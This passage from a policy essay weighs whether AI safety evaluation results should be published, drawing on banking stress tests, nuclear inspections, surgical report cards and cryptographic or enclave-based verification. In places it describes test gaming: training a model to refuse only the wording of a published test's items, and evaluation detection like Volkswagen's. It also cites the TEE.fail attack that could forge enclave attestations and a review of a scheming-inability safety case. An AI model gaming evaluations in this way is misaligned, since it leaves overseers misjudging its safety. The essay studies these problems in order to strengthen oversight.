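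In 2024, researchers at Scale AI measured this effect, known as test contamination, with roughly 1,200 new arithmetic problems written to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the most capable models showed little or no drop. Contamination can therefore distort comparisons between models, though not always by much.

The risk of contamination is a good reason to hide a test's questions, mainly from developers, but not to hide the score. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer can record an evaluator's questions if the evaluator reaches the model through the developer's servers. A developer that has already seen the questions can't plausibly say that it is keeping its score from the public to prevent contamination.

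Keeping questions secret prevents outsiders from finding faults like those in SWE-bench Pro. Testers could get some of the benefits of both secrecy and publication by using secret questions for a few months, then publishing them when a new set is ready. Outsiders would still discover any faults, but later.

### Trade secrets

A full evaluation report can help competitors copy a developer's methods, as METR accepted when it reviewed Anthropic's redactions. Even the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal something about its design, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

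Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, explain why a regulator shouldn't give much weight to the money a firm loses when its competitors learn something from published results. Those competitors gain, so society as a whole may lose little or nothing. This argument, made about banks, is weaker for AI because a government may care a great deal whether the competitor is in China, and because a developer may spend less on better safeguards if its competitors can copy them immediately.

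Some reasons for commercial secrecy are against the public interest. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer might hide its training data to avoid copyright claims. It might also be vague about which version of a model an evaluator tested, because one version may do better in tests and another may be more useful to customers.

It is difficult to protect real secrets without letting companies hide bad news. According to Charnock and colleagues, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed letting developers redact commercially sensitive information from outside evaluators' reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. This is a sensible rule, but an unfavourable finding is nearly always commercially sensitive in the ordinary sense, so someone other than the developer should decide what may be redacted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticises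 a developer that promised to publish its evaluations while protecting sensitive information, because the developer gave too little detail in advance about what it would redact.

### Would people say less?

Employees may be less willing to admit mistakes if their words could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The American nuclear industry is a useful place to look for evidence because it has run confidential and public inspections side by side for more than 40 years.

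After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that run nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant, watching people work and interviewing them. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5 but doesn't publish the grade or the report. The heads of the other companies learn the grade, and the industry's insurer considers it when setting premiums. A poor grade therefore costs the plant's owner money and embarrasses its chief executive in front of peers.

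INPO's supporters credit confidentiality with making workers candid. American reactors did become much more reliable, with a typical reactor going from several automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But every operator had joined INPO, so there is no comparison group, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its own rules after the accident. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from INPO, let alone from its secrecy.

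INPO has also always worked alongside a public regulator. The NRC keeps at least two inspectors at each plant, as Charnock and colleagues note, and it publishes most of its inspection reports. INPO privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's private criticism seems to have become much more effective once the regulator acted publicly.

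Inspectors who report confidentially and inspectors who publish their findings can also miss the same problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

Banking supervisors make a similar case for confidentiality. According to *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure*, publishing the results of routine bank examinations could make it harder for supervisors to collect information. But in the economic model in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), a regulator that keeps results confidential can get banks to tell the truth only by sometimes being lenient with them. In that model, disclosure is better when the regulator's own method of assessing banks is relatively inaccurate. Tests of AI systems are still immature, so if this result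 applies to AI at all, it supports disclosure.

Publication can be worthwhile even if it makes people less frank, because the company may repair a larger share of the flaws they report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff tell a confidential reviewer about 90 flaws and the company repairs half of them, or 45. If the prospect of publication led staff to mention only 60, the company would have to repair more than 75% of them for publication to leave the system safer. INPO's experience at Peach Bottom suggests that the repair rate can be low when nobody outside is watching.

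Evaluators can also publish what they learn from interviews while protecting the people who spoke. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system where American pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in an AI company where only three people work on a particular safeguard, but an evaluator could combine several interviews into one finding.

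Charnock and colleagues warn that AI company employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere when outside evaluators are present. That could happen even if the evaluators published nothing, because employees may fear their managers more than they fear the public.

### When the score becomes the target

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of coronary bypass patients, first by hospital in New York and later by surgeon in both states. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can notice risks that aren't in the data. A surgeon could therefore improve his ranking by turning away the patients who seemed most likely to die.

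Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used the records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to check whether this happened, comparing changes in the two states with changes in the rest of the country. Hospitals can choose whom to operate on, so studying only surgery patients could have hidden the problem. The researchers therefore also followed about 1.8 million heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away.

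Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to those in other states. Dranove and colleagues measured illness by hospital spending in the year before surgery, which fell by 4–5%. More heart attack patients had bypass surgery, but the whole increase was among the healthier ones. Sicker patients had fewer operations of another kind to open blocked arteries. The share of them who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, compared with a normal rate of roughly 9%. The evidence on whether more of them died was mixed.

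Among people who had bypass surgery, however, the death rate fell by about one percentage point. Somebody who looked only at the published measure would have concluded that the report cards were saving lives.

An AI developer could produce a similar illusion by training a model to refuse the kinds of requests in a published test. The model's score would improve even if the model still answered equally dangerous requests that were worded differently. A developer could also decline tests that its model would probably fail, as a surgeon might decline a risky patient.

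Dranove and colleagues didn't conclude that all report cards are harmful. Their data covered only the first few years, and the cards had some benefits, such as sending more of the sickest heart attack patients to teaching hospitals. They suggested that states might do better by reporting results for everyone with a particular illness, because surgeons can't choose who gets ill. Similarly, AI testers could choose the tests themselves, report all of them, and reword the questions each time.

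Keeping results private may also weaken the pressure on providers to improve. A review of this research in Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concluded that report cards affected quality and patient selection only when the public could see them. A developer also has a strong reason to chase a confidential score if officials use it to decide whether the developer may release a model.

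Hiding the exact method from companies is a better defence than hiding the result from the public. Goldstein and Sapra advise bank regulators not to reveal the full model behind their stress tests, which estimate how much money banks would lose in a severe recession. If banks knew the full model, they could arrange their loans to pass the test and stop developing their own ways of measuring risk.

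By contrast, a recent memo from the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (2025), proposed publishing the equations, variables and coefficients in its stress test models every year. Industry groups including SIFMA (2026) argued that the law requires this because the results determine how much capital banks must hold. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026), a member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected that opening the models to public comment would make the tests stagnate. If governments start to use AI tests to block releases, developers may likewise demand that the test methods be published, even though they now resist publication of the results.

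### Misreading and panic

Even the word "pass" can confuse people, because a model that passes a test of dangerous abilities has shown that it can do something dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds that the danger may be limited, since a model that answers biology questions correctly may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. Scores can also change a great deal when testers reword their prompts.

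A low score can lead readers to underestimate a model, because testers may have failed to bring out what it can do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating the results as a lower bound on a model's abilities. A published report can include this warning, which a one-sentence assurance after a closed briefing usually omits.

The fear that bad news will cause a panic is more justified in banking. Depositors may rush to withdraw their money from a sound bank because they expect others to, and the rush can ruin it. In April 2009, the American government was about to finish testing the country's 19 largest banks. Hennessey (2009), a former White House economic adviser, acknowledged in *Should bank stress test results be public* that there was a small chance of a run if the results were published. He still favoured publication because he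 thought it much more likely that investors would be somewhat better informed and nothing terrible would happen.

The results came out on 7 May. Ten banks together needed about $75 billion more capital, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America, according to the Honolulu Advertiser. No bank run followed. Goldstein and Sapra suggest that the test worked largely because regulators had said in advance what banks needed to pass, what failing banks would have to do and how supervisors would respond. The government had also offered capital to banks that couldn't raise it privately, so the episode doesn't show that publishing bad news is safe without a plan for dealing with it.

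European regulators published much more favorable results in July 2010. Only seven of 91 banks failed, according to RTÉ. The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests* reported that Ireland's two largest banks, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, had passed and that their shares had risen. By the end of November, both banks were waiting for a bailout, according to Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010).

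People who trusted the European results were misled because the test was too weak, but secrecy wouldn't have made the banks any stronger. The European commissioner Olli Rehn said that regulators had applied the test inconsistently and that future tests should check whether banks could get hold of cash, EUobserver reported. He also called for the "fullest possible transparency". Some of the weakness was already visible, because RTÉ had explained that Allied Irish Banks' pass assumed it would raise another €7.4 billion. A careful reader could have discounted the result, but not if the regulators had announced only that the banks were sound.

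Goldstein and Sapra describe how disclosure can also prevent banks from insuring one another. Suppose two banks have assets worth 90 and 130, and each gets into serious trouble if its assets are worth less than 100. If nobody knows which bank is weaker, the banks can agree to share their assets equally and end up with 110 each. If a regulator reveals the figures first, the stronger bank will refuse. In a crisis, though, total secrecy can stop banks from dealing with one another, so some disclosure is necessary. Goldstein and Sapra conclude that publishing stress test results is beneficial overall, though they often prefer figures for the whole banking system to figures for each bank.

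Most of these harms have no close equivalent in AI. A model doesn't become more dangerous because its customers leave, and an average for the whole industry would do little to help someone decide whether to trust a particular deployment. When the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results in 2020, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argued in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that this would make the tests less credible and risk instability. Secrecy can also cause alarm, because people may suspect the worst.

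### Would companies stop cooperating?

Developers might refuse voluntary testing if evaluators published unfavourable conclusions. This risk is the best argument for withholding a civilian test's conclusion. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that even sharing detailed results with other countries' testing institutes could damage relations with developers. If the only choice is between a confidential test and no test, the confidential test is better, because the developer may fix the problems the testers find.

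But this reason for accepting secrecy applies only while testing is voluntary. Illinois will soon require an audit, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Governments and evaluators can ask for more disclosure once a company has committed itself.

Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary and a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. They warn that a bare statement can create a false sense of security, because people may take the company's participation as a sign that its practices are adequate.

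They also discuss letting a developer block a report as long as the evaluator can still announce the purpose and dates of the review. Anthropic's veto over METR's review worked much the same way. The usual concerns about attackers, contamination and trade secrets don't justify hiding that a civilian review took place, who conducted it or broadly what it covered.

### Military secrets and embarrassing ones

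Officials have further reasons for secrecy when the military deploys a model. An enemy usually can't test a model on a classified network, so he may learn something from a published result that he couldn't learn otherwise. If he knew that a model often failed to recognise vehicles in snow, he could move his vehicles in winter. Test questions might reveal what intelligence agencies know about his weapons. He could also combine individually harmless facts, such as a delivery date, a supplier and a unit's location, to work out what the model is for.

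Even a conclusion can be sensitive when it concerns a particular military task, but it is much less so when it covers many systems. In 2018 the GAO reported that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that they had tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two testers took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control of it. The GAO didn't name the systems, so readers learned that the problem was widespread without learning which weapon to attack.

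Officials can also use classification to avoid embarrassment. President Obama's 2009 order on classification prohibited officials from using it to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can't easily detect violations because they can't read the documents. Even honest officials have good reason to classify too much, because they may lose their jobs for revealing a real secret but rarely face consequences for classifying a harmless document.

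In 1948 a US Air Force bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians who died sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, citing military secrecy, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. One victim's daughter found a declassified copy in 2000. It described an engine fire and neglected maintenance but gave no details of the secret equipment. A later court refused to reopen the case, partly because information about how the bomber worked could have been sensitive at the time. That may be true, but the secrecy also hid evidence of the Air Force's negligence.

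Government agencies have often kept more secret than they needed to. An American panel hears appeals from people after agencies refuse their requests to declassify documents. Between 1996 and 2012, it released at least some additional text in about two-thirds of the documents it considered. The figure for all classified documents could be much lower, because people probably appeal when they think they have a good case, and some of the secrets had become old.

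If a military AI model keeps confusing ambulances with troop carriers, publishing that fact could help an enemy exploit the error, and it would make the officials who bought the model look careless. Because those officials have a reason to hide the error, they shouldn't decide alone whether to classify it. An inspector general or another body outside the purchasing office could review the decision, set a date for reconsidering it, and publish the number of serious failures that remain secret.

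## Can outsiders check a claim while the sensitive evidence stays secret?

An inspector who reviews what a defence ministry classifies would give outsiders some protection without showing them the evidence. Several other arrangements could do the same, some through institutions, such as an auditor who vouches for a published summary, and others through cryptography. Outsiders still have to trust somebody under all of these arrangements, but usually fewer people and about fewer things.

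| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Whom they still have to trust | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary that an auditor attests is fair | That a named auditor has read the full report and vouches for the summary | The auditor | An accurate summary can leave out a worrying near miss |
| Independent review of redactions | How many cuts the reviewer allowed, and whether they affect the conclusion | The reviewer | The reviewer defers to the company or agency about what is dangerous |
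| Right to publish disagreement | Whether an auditor objected, and roughly why | The auditor's willingness to use the right | The auditor keeps quiet in the hope of more work |
| Public register of tests | Whether every registered test produced a result | Whoever has to register the tests | Developers run unregistered tests first |
| Timed release | The hidden text itself, eventually | Whoever can extend the deadline | The text comes out too late to matter |
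| Unclassified annex to a secret certification | The signed conclusion and its general grounds | Officials who have read both versions | The annex sounds more certain than the original |

### Summaries that an auditor stands behind

Brundage and colleagues suggest that the audited company could publish a summary of the audit report, and that the auditor would attest that the summary is fair. The public would learn the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. The report itself would list the auditor's reservations and what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. Another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps.

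With this attestation, outsiders no longer have to trust the company's choice of what to include. But "fair" is a matter of judgement. Charnock and colleagues warn of pressure to omit a near miss from a summary because it caused no harm, even if it revealed an important weakness. An auditor could make a narrower promise that leaves less room for judgement, such as that the summary mentions every reservation in the full report.

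A public summary can show outsiders what a review left out, as a report by the security consultancy NCC Group (2025) does. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing users' data privately in the cloud. The report lists the components they examined and two they did not, the phone apps and the underlying hardware-based security platform, so readers can see that the review provides no assurance about the hardware. Writing the public report took 15 of the 100 person-days, a modest amount of extra work to inform outsiders.

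### Redactions and disagreement

Charnock and colleagues would give developers only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would tell readers whether the redactions affect its conclusions, as METR did for Anthropic. Developers and evaluators will sometimes disagree about what is sensitive, so Brundage and colleagues would send disputes to an arbitrator or, once one exists, a standards body.

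Readers also need to know where a report omits information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a report on the risks of their internal AI use, and let METR publish the report without their approval. These terms were unusually generous, but Charnock and colleagues point out that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. METR could have published the number of omissions and the reason for each at almost no risk.

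A reviewer of classified text would need a security clearance, and the government might insist on making the final decision. In that case, the reviewer should at least be free to say publicly that officials overruled it.

The right to publish disagreement mainly raises the chance that outsiders hear an objection, which was the weakest step in the earlier probability model. The right isn't very useful unless it rules out a veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's review. Auditors may also need legal protection. Brundage and colleagues worry that a developer could sue a much smaller auditor over an honest report that hurt the developer's share price, and propose a legal "safe harbor" for auditors who follow good practice.

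Published criticism can also make developers less cooperative. The reviewers acknowledged this risk in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), after finding "important gaps and shortcomings" in Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme (pursue hidden goals while deceiving people). Developers and reviewers could address this by agreeing on publication before the review begins, when neither side knows whether the findings will be embarrassing.

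Developers could also present the strongest counterarguments to their own safety conclusions in their reports, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends. An auditor could then confirm that these counterarguments include the objections it raised in private.

### Registers, deadlines and annexes

A register would work best if testers made an entry before each test, naming the developer, the model version, the tester, the general subject and the date the result was due. If no result appeared, anyone could ask why. Charnock and colleagues note that without a register, developers may be more willing to commission a review when they expect a good result. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to record their questions, measurements and criteria for success in advance, so that nobody can change the pass mark after seeing the scores.

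A complete list can reveal a lot, as an example from medicine shows. In 2008, Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the US drug regulator's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, journals had never published 22 and had published 11 in a way that made the results look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that nearly every trial had succeeded.

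Timed release means publishing each hidden passage on a set date unless a reviewer agrees to extend the deadline. The American government's usual deadline for automatically declassifying historically valuable records is 25 years, which is too long to help outsiders judge an AI model that the military may replace within months. A review every six months would be more suitable. Some extensions would be justified because a model's successor may share its weaknesses, but the reviewer could publish how many it grants.

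Officials can also attach an unclassified annex to a secret certification, much as JASON publishes unclassified summaries of its work on nuclear weapons. But the public version may sound more certain than the secret one. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies published a paper on Iraq's weapons that drew on a classified estimate. It dropped many of the phrases that marked judgements as uncertain and didn't identify the agencies that disagreed. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that this had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. Doubts would be harder to drop if everyone who signed the secret version, including the dissenters, also had to sign the annex.

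### Fingerprints of secret documents

A company can publish a hash of a secret report so that outsiders can later detect any change to the report. Cryptographers call this a commitment. A hash is a string that a computer calculates from a file using a public formula. One common formula, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one.

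The procedure is simple:

1. The auditor finishes the report and adds a long random number to the file.
2. The auditor calculates the hash and publishes it with the date.
3. Months or years later, somebody releases the report and the random number.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash again and check that it matches.

Without the random number, an outsider who knew the secret text was either "pass" or "fail" could hash both words and see which one matched. An auditor can also hash each paragraph separately, with its own random number. The company could then release one paragraph, and readers could confirm that it came from the original while the rest stayed secret.

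Fingerprints could have helped in the dispute over OpenAI's contract, in which a government lawyer first confirmed and then disowned a document that asked for models with "minimal refusal rates". If the parties had published a fingerprint of each clause when they signed, the government could have released the disputed clause with its random number. A journalist could then have checked within minutes whether the clause was in the signed contract.

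A commitment doesn't show that a report is true, because a dishonest report can be fingerprinted too. A company could also commit to two reports, one favourable and one not, and later release only the favourable one. A register could prevent this by accepting only one fingerprint for each audit. If nobody ever releases the report, outsiders have nothing to check the fingerprint against.

Commitments may be more useful for records of how people use a model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, describes a system that collects and commits to evidence separately from evaluating it. A ministry could similarly publish a fingerprint of its usage logs every day. An inspector who read the logs two years later could tell whether anyone had edited them since, but not whether the ministry had logged everything.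 MIRI's design partly addresses this by collecting evidence with network taps, devices that copy the traffic between computers.

### Testing a model without taking it away

Some tests are difficult because the developer and the evaluator each need something that the other wants to hide. Bucknall and colleagues define this using sets. Let P be the information a party wants to keep private and R the information it needs from the other party, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. They have a mutual privacy problem if both of these overlaps contain something:

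P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub>

For example, an evaluator may need to look inside a model whose weights the owner keeps secret. The owner may want to watch what the evaluator does, but watching would reveal the test questions.

Evaluators have good reason to hide their methods. Volkswagen installed software in some of its cars that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, then changed how the engine's controls behaved. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is happening and controls the system throughout. Some developers promise not to record certain customers' questions, but an evaluator may be unable to check that they keep the promise.

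A neutral intermediary that saw everything could solve the problem, but both sides would have to trust it, and the developer would have to give up some control. Confidential computing replaces the intermediary with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test that works roughly like this:

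1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can recognise a genuine chip's signature.
2. One party starts the enclave, and the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the results. Both parties check that these hashes match the software they agreed to use.
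4. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. Both parties approve the test code. The enclave runs it and releases only the agreed results.

The last step is awkward because the code may contain trade secrets, and neither party wants to approve code it can't read. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only a list of basic operations that can't send data out of the enclave.

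In 2024, Anthropic and UK AISI ran an early trial that used only public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial that used real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). AVERI, an auditing institute where Brundage works, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model, on questions that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of private questions. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions. Trask and colleagues don't report how the model scored, so the public learned about the method but not about the model's safety.

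The pilot also depended heavily on trusting Google. Enclaves protect users on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer won't collude against them, but Google was both the cloud provider and the model's developer. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, admit that AVERI couldn't inspect all the code and that Google's own services signed and verified the report on what software was running. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

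Attackers can also break the hardware's protection. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack, TEE.fail, that extracts secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD servers using less than $1,000 of equipment. Some of those keys would let an attacker forge the signed report. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a cloud provider has. Trask and colleagues' claim that a cloud provider couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory therefore looks too confident.

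Enclaves are probably good enough for ordinary tests when the parties already trust each other to some extent. Methods for using them to look inside a model are less developed. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, combines an enclave, an interface that shows evaluators some of the model's internal signals, and controls on what evaluators can take out. It describes the underlying hardware technology as "production-ready" but says the interface still needs to be built and tested.

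One early test suggests that speed won't be the main obstacle. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain examined the internal activity of a model with about 744 billion parameters inside an enclave. Confidential computing added 33–38% to the running time, mostly because the tools made the processor and the graphics chips exchange many more encrypted messages. An auditor could easily tolerate that delay, though McCann-Sayles and Verma have an interest in a good result because they work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now the bigger burden.

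Protection against a determined attacker is much less certain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure evaluations of this kind were one to four years away and might need new chips. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those anyone has implemented.

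An enclave by itself reassures only the two parties. To reassure the public as well, *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the hardware sign the results and the parties publish them in a registry, where users could check that the system they were using had passed. The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud. On a classified network, a cleared inspector could compare the installed version's fingerprint with that of the version the auditors tested, and publish only whether they matched. The fingerprint would have to cover the filters and settings as well as the weights, because changing any of these can change how the system behaves. Even then, outsiders would know only that a particular test had run on a particular system, not whether the test was good.

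### What a classified deployment could publish

Suppose the defence ministry in the opening example uses a language model on its classified network to summarise intelligence reports and draft plans. A legislative committee hires three auditors with security clearances and lets them see the model and the usage logs. The public then receives the following (the details are invented):

| Part | What the public reads |
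|---|---|
| Claims | The model invents a source in fewer than 1 in 200 summaries. Its safeguards stop at least 95% of attempts at misuse. Staff don't use it for domestic surveillance. The ministry has legal authority to use it. |
| Test scope | 3,000 summaries, 400 attempts to defeat the safeguards, and 2,000 requests drawn at random from the million in the logs. The auditors didn't test plan drafting. |
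| Auditors' conclusion | They found six summaries with invented sources, ten successful attempts at misuse, and no surveillance in the sample. They consider the first two claims supported. |
| Dissent | One auditor thinks the log sample is too small to say anything useful about surveillance. The ministry disagrees. |
| Redaction review | An independent reviewer allowed 14 of the 17 cuts that the ministry wanted. One of the 14 affects the conclusion about safeguards. |
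| Expiry date | Six months from now, or as soon as the ministry changes the model, its safeguards or the rules for using it. |

The ministry doesn't reveal which units use the model, what the reports are about, or how the auditors defeated the safeguards. A hostile government would learn that the model sometimes invents sources, which it could have guessed. If the exact failure rates were sensitive, the ministry could publish ranges.

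This information supports some of the claims much better than others:

| Claim | Support | What outsiders still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves as intended | Good for summaries, none for plans | That the auditors counted correctly and that the test resembled real work |
| The safeguards resist misuse | Moderate | That attackers don't have better methods, and that the hidden passage isn't alarming |
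| The ministry respects the limits on use | Weak | That the logs are complete and that the auditors and the public mean the same thing by "surveillance" |
| The deployment is lawful | Almost none | The ministry's legal reasoning, unless it publishes that too |

Six invented sources in 3,000 summaries is a rate of 0.2%. The true rate is probably between 0.07% and 0.44%, which is below the 0.5% the ministry claimed. The safeguards also met the ministry's target, but that result is less reassuring. If each attempt has a 2.5% chance of success, someone who made 28 independent attempts without being caught would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

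The dissenting auditor is right about surveillance. Finding no violations in 2,000 random requests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, or 1,500 violations among the million requests. An official could spy on a few journalists with far fewer violations than that. The auditors would do better to search the logs for citizens' names as well as sampling at random. The ministry could also publish daily fingerprints of the logs so that nobody could edit them unnoticed before the auditors arrived.

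The auditors can add little on legality, but the ministry could publish most of its legal reasoning, because explaining what a statute permits rarely requires mentioning operations. Outside lawyers could then check the argument, and the public would have to trust the ministry only about the facts it had applied the law to. In 2011, Senator Wyden wanted the US government to publish its legal reasoning on the Patriot Act.

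The expiry date prevents the ministry from citing an old audit indefinitely. If six months pass without a new audit, outsiders will know that the system no longer has a valid independent one, even if the ministry says nothing. They would be less likely to notice if a change to the model made the audit expire early, because the ministry could make the change without telling anyone. The committee could therefore require the ministry to announce the date of any change that invalidates the audit, without describing the change.
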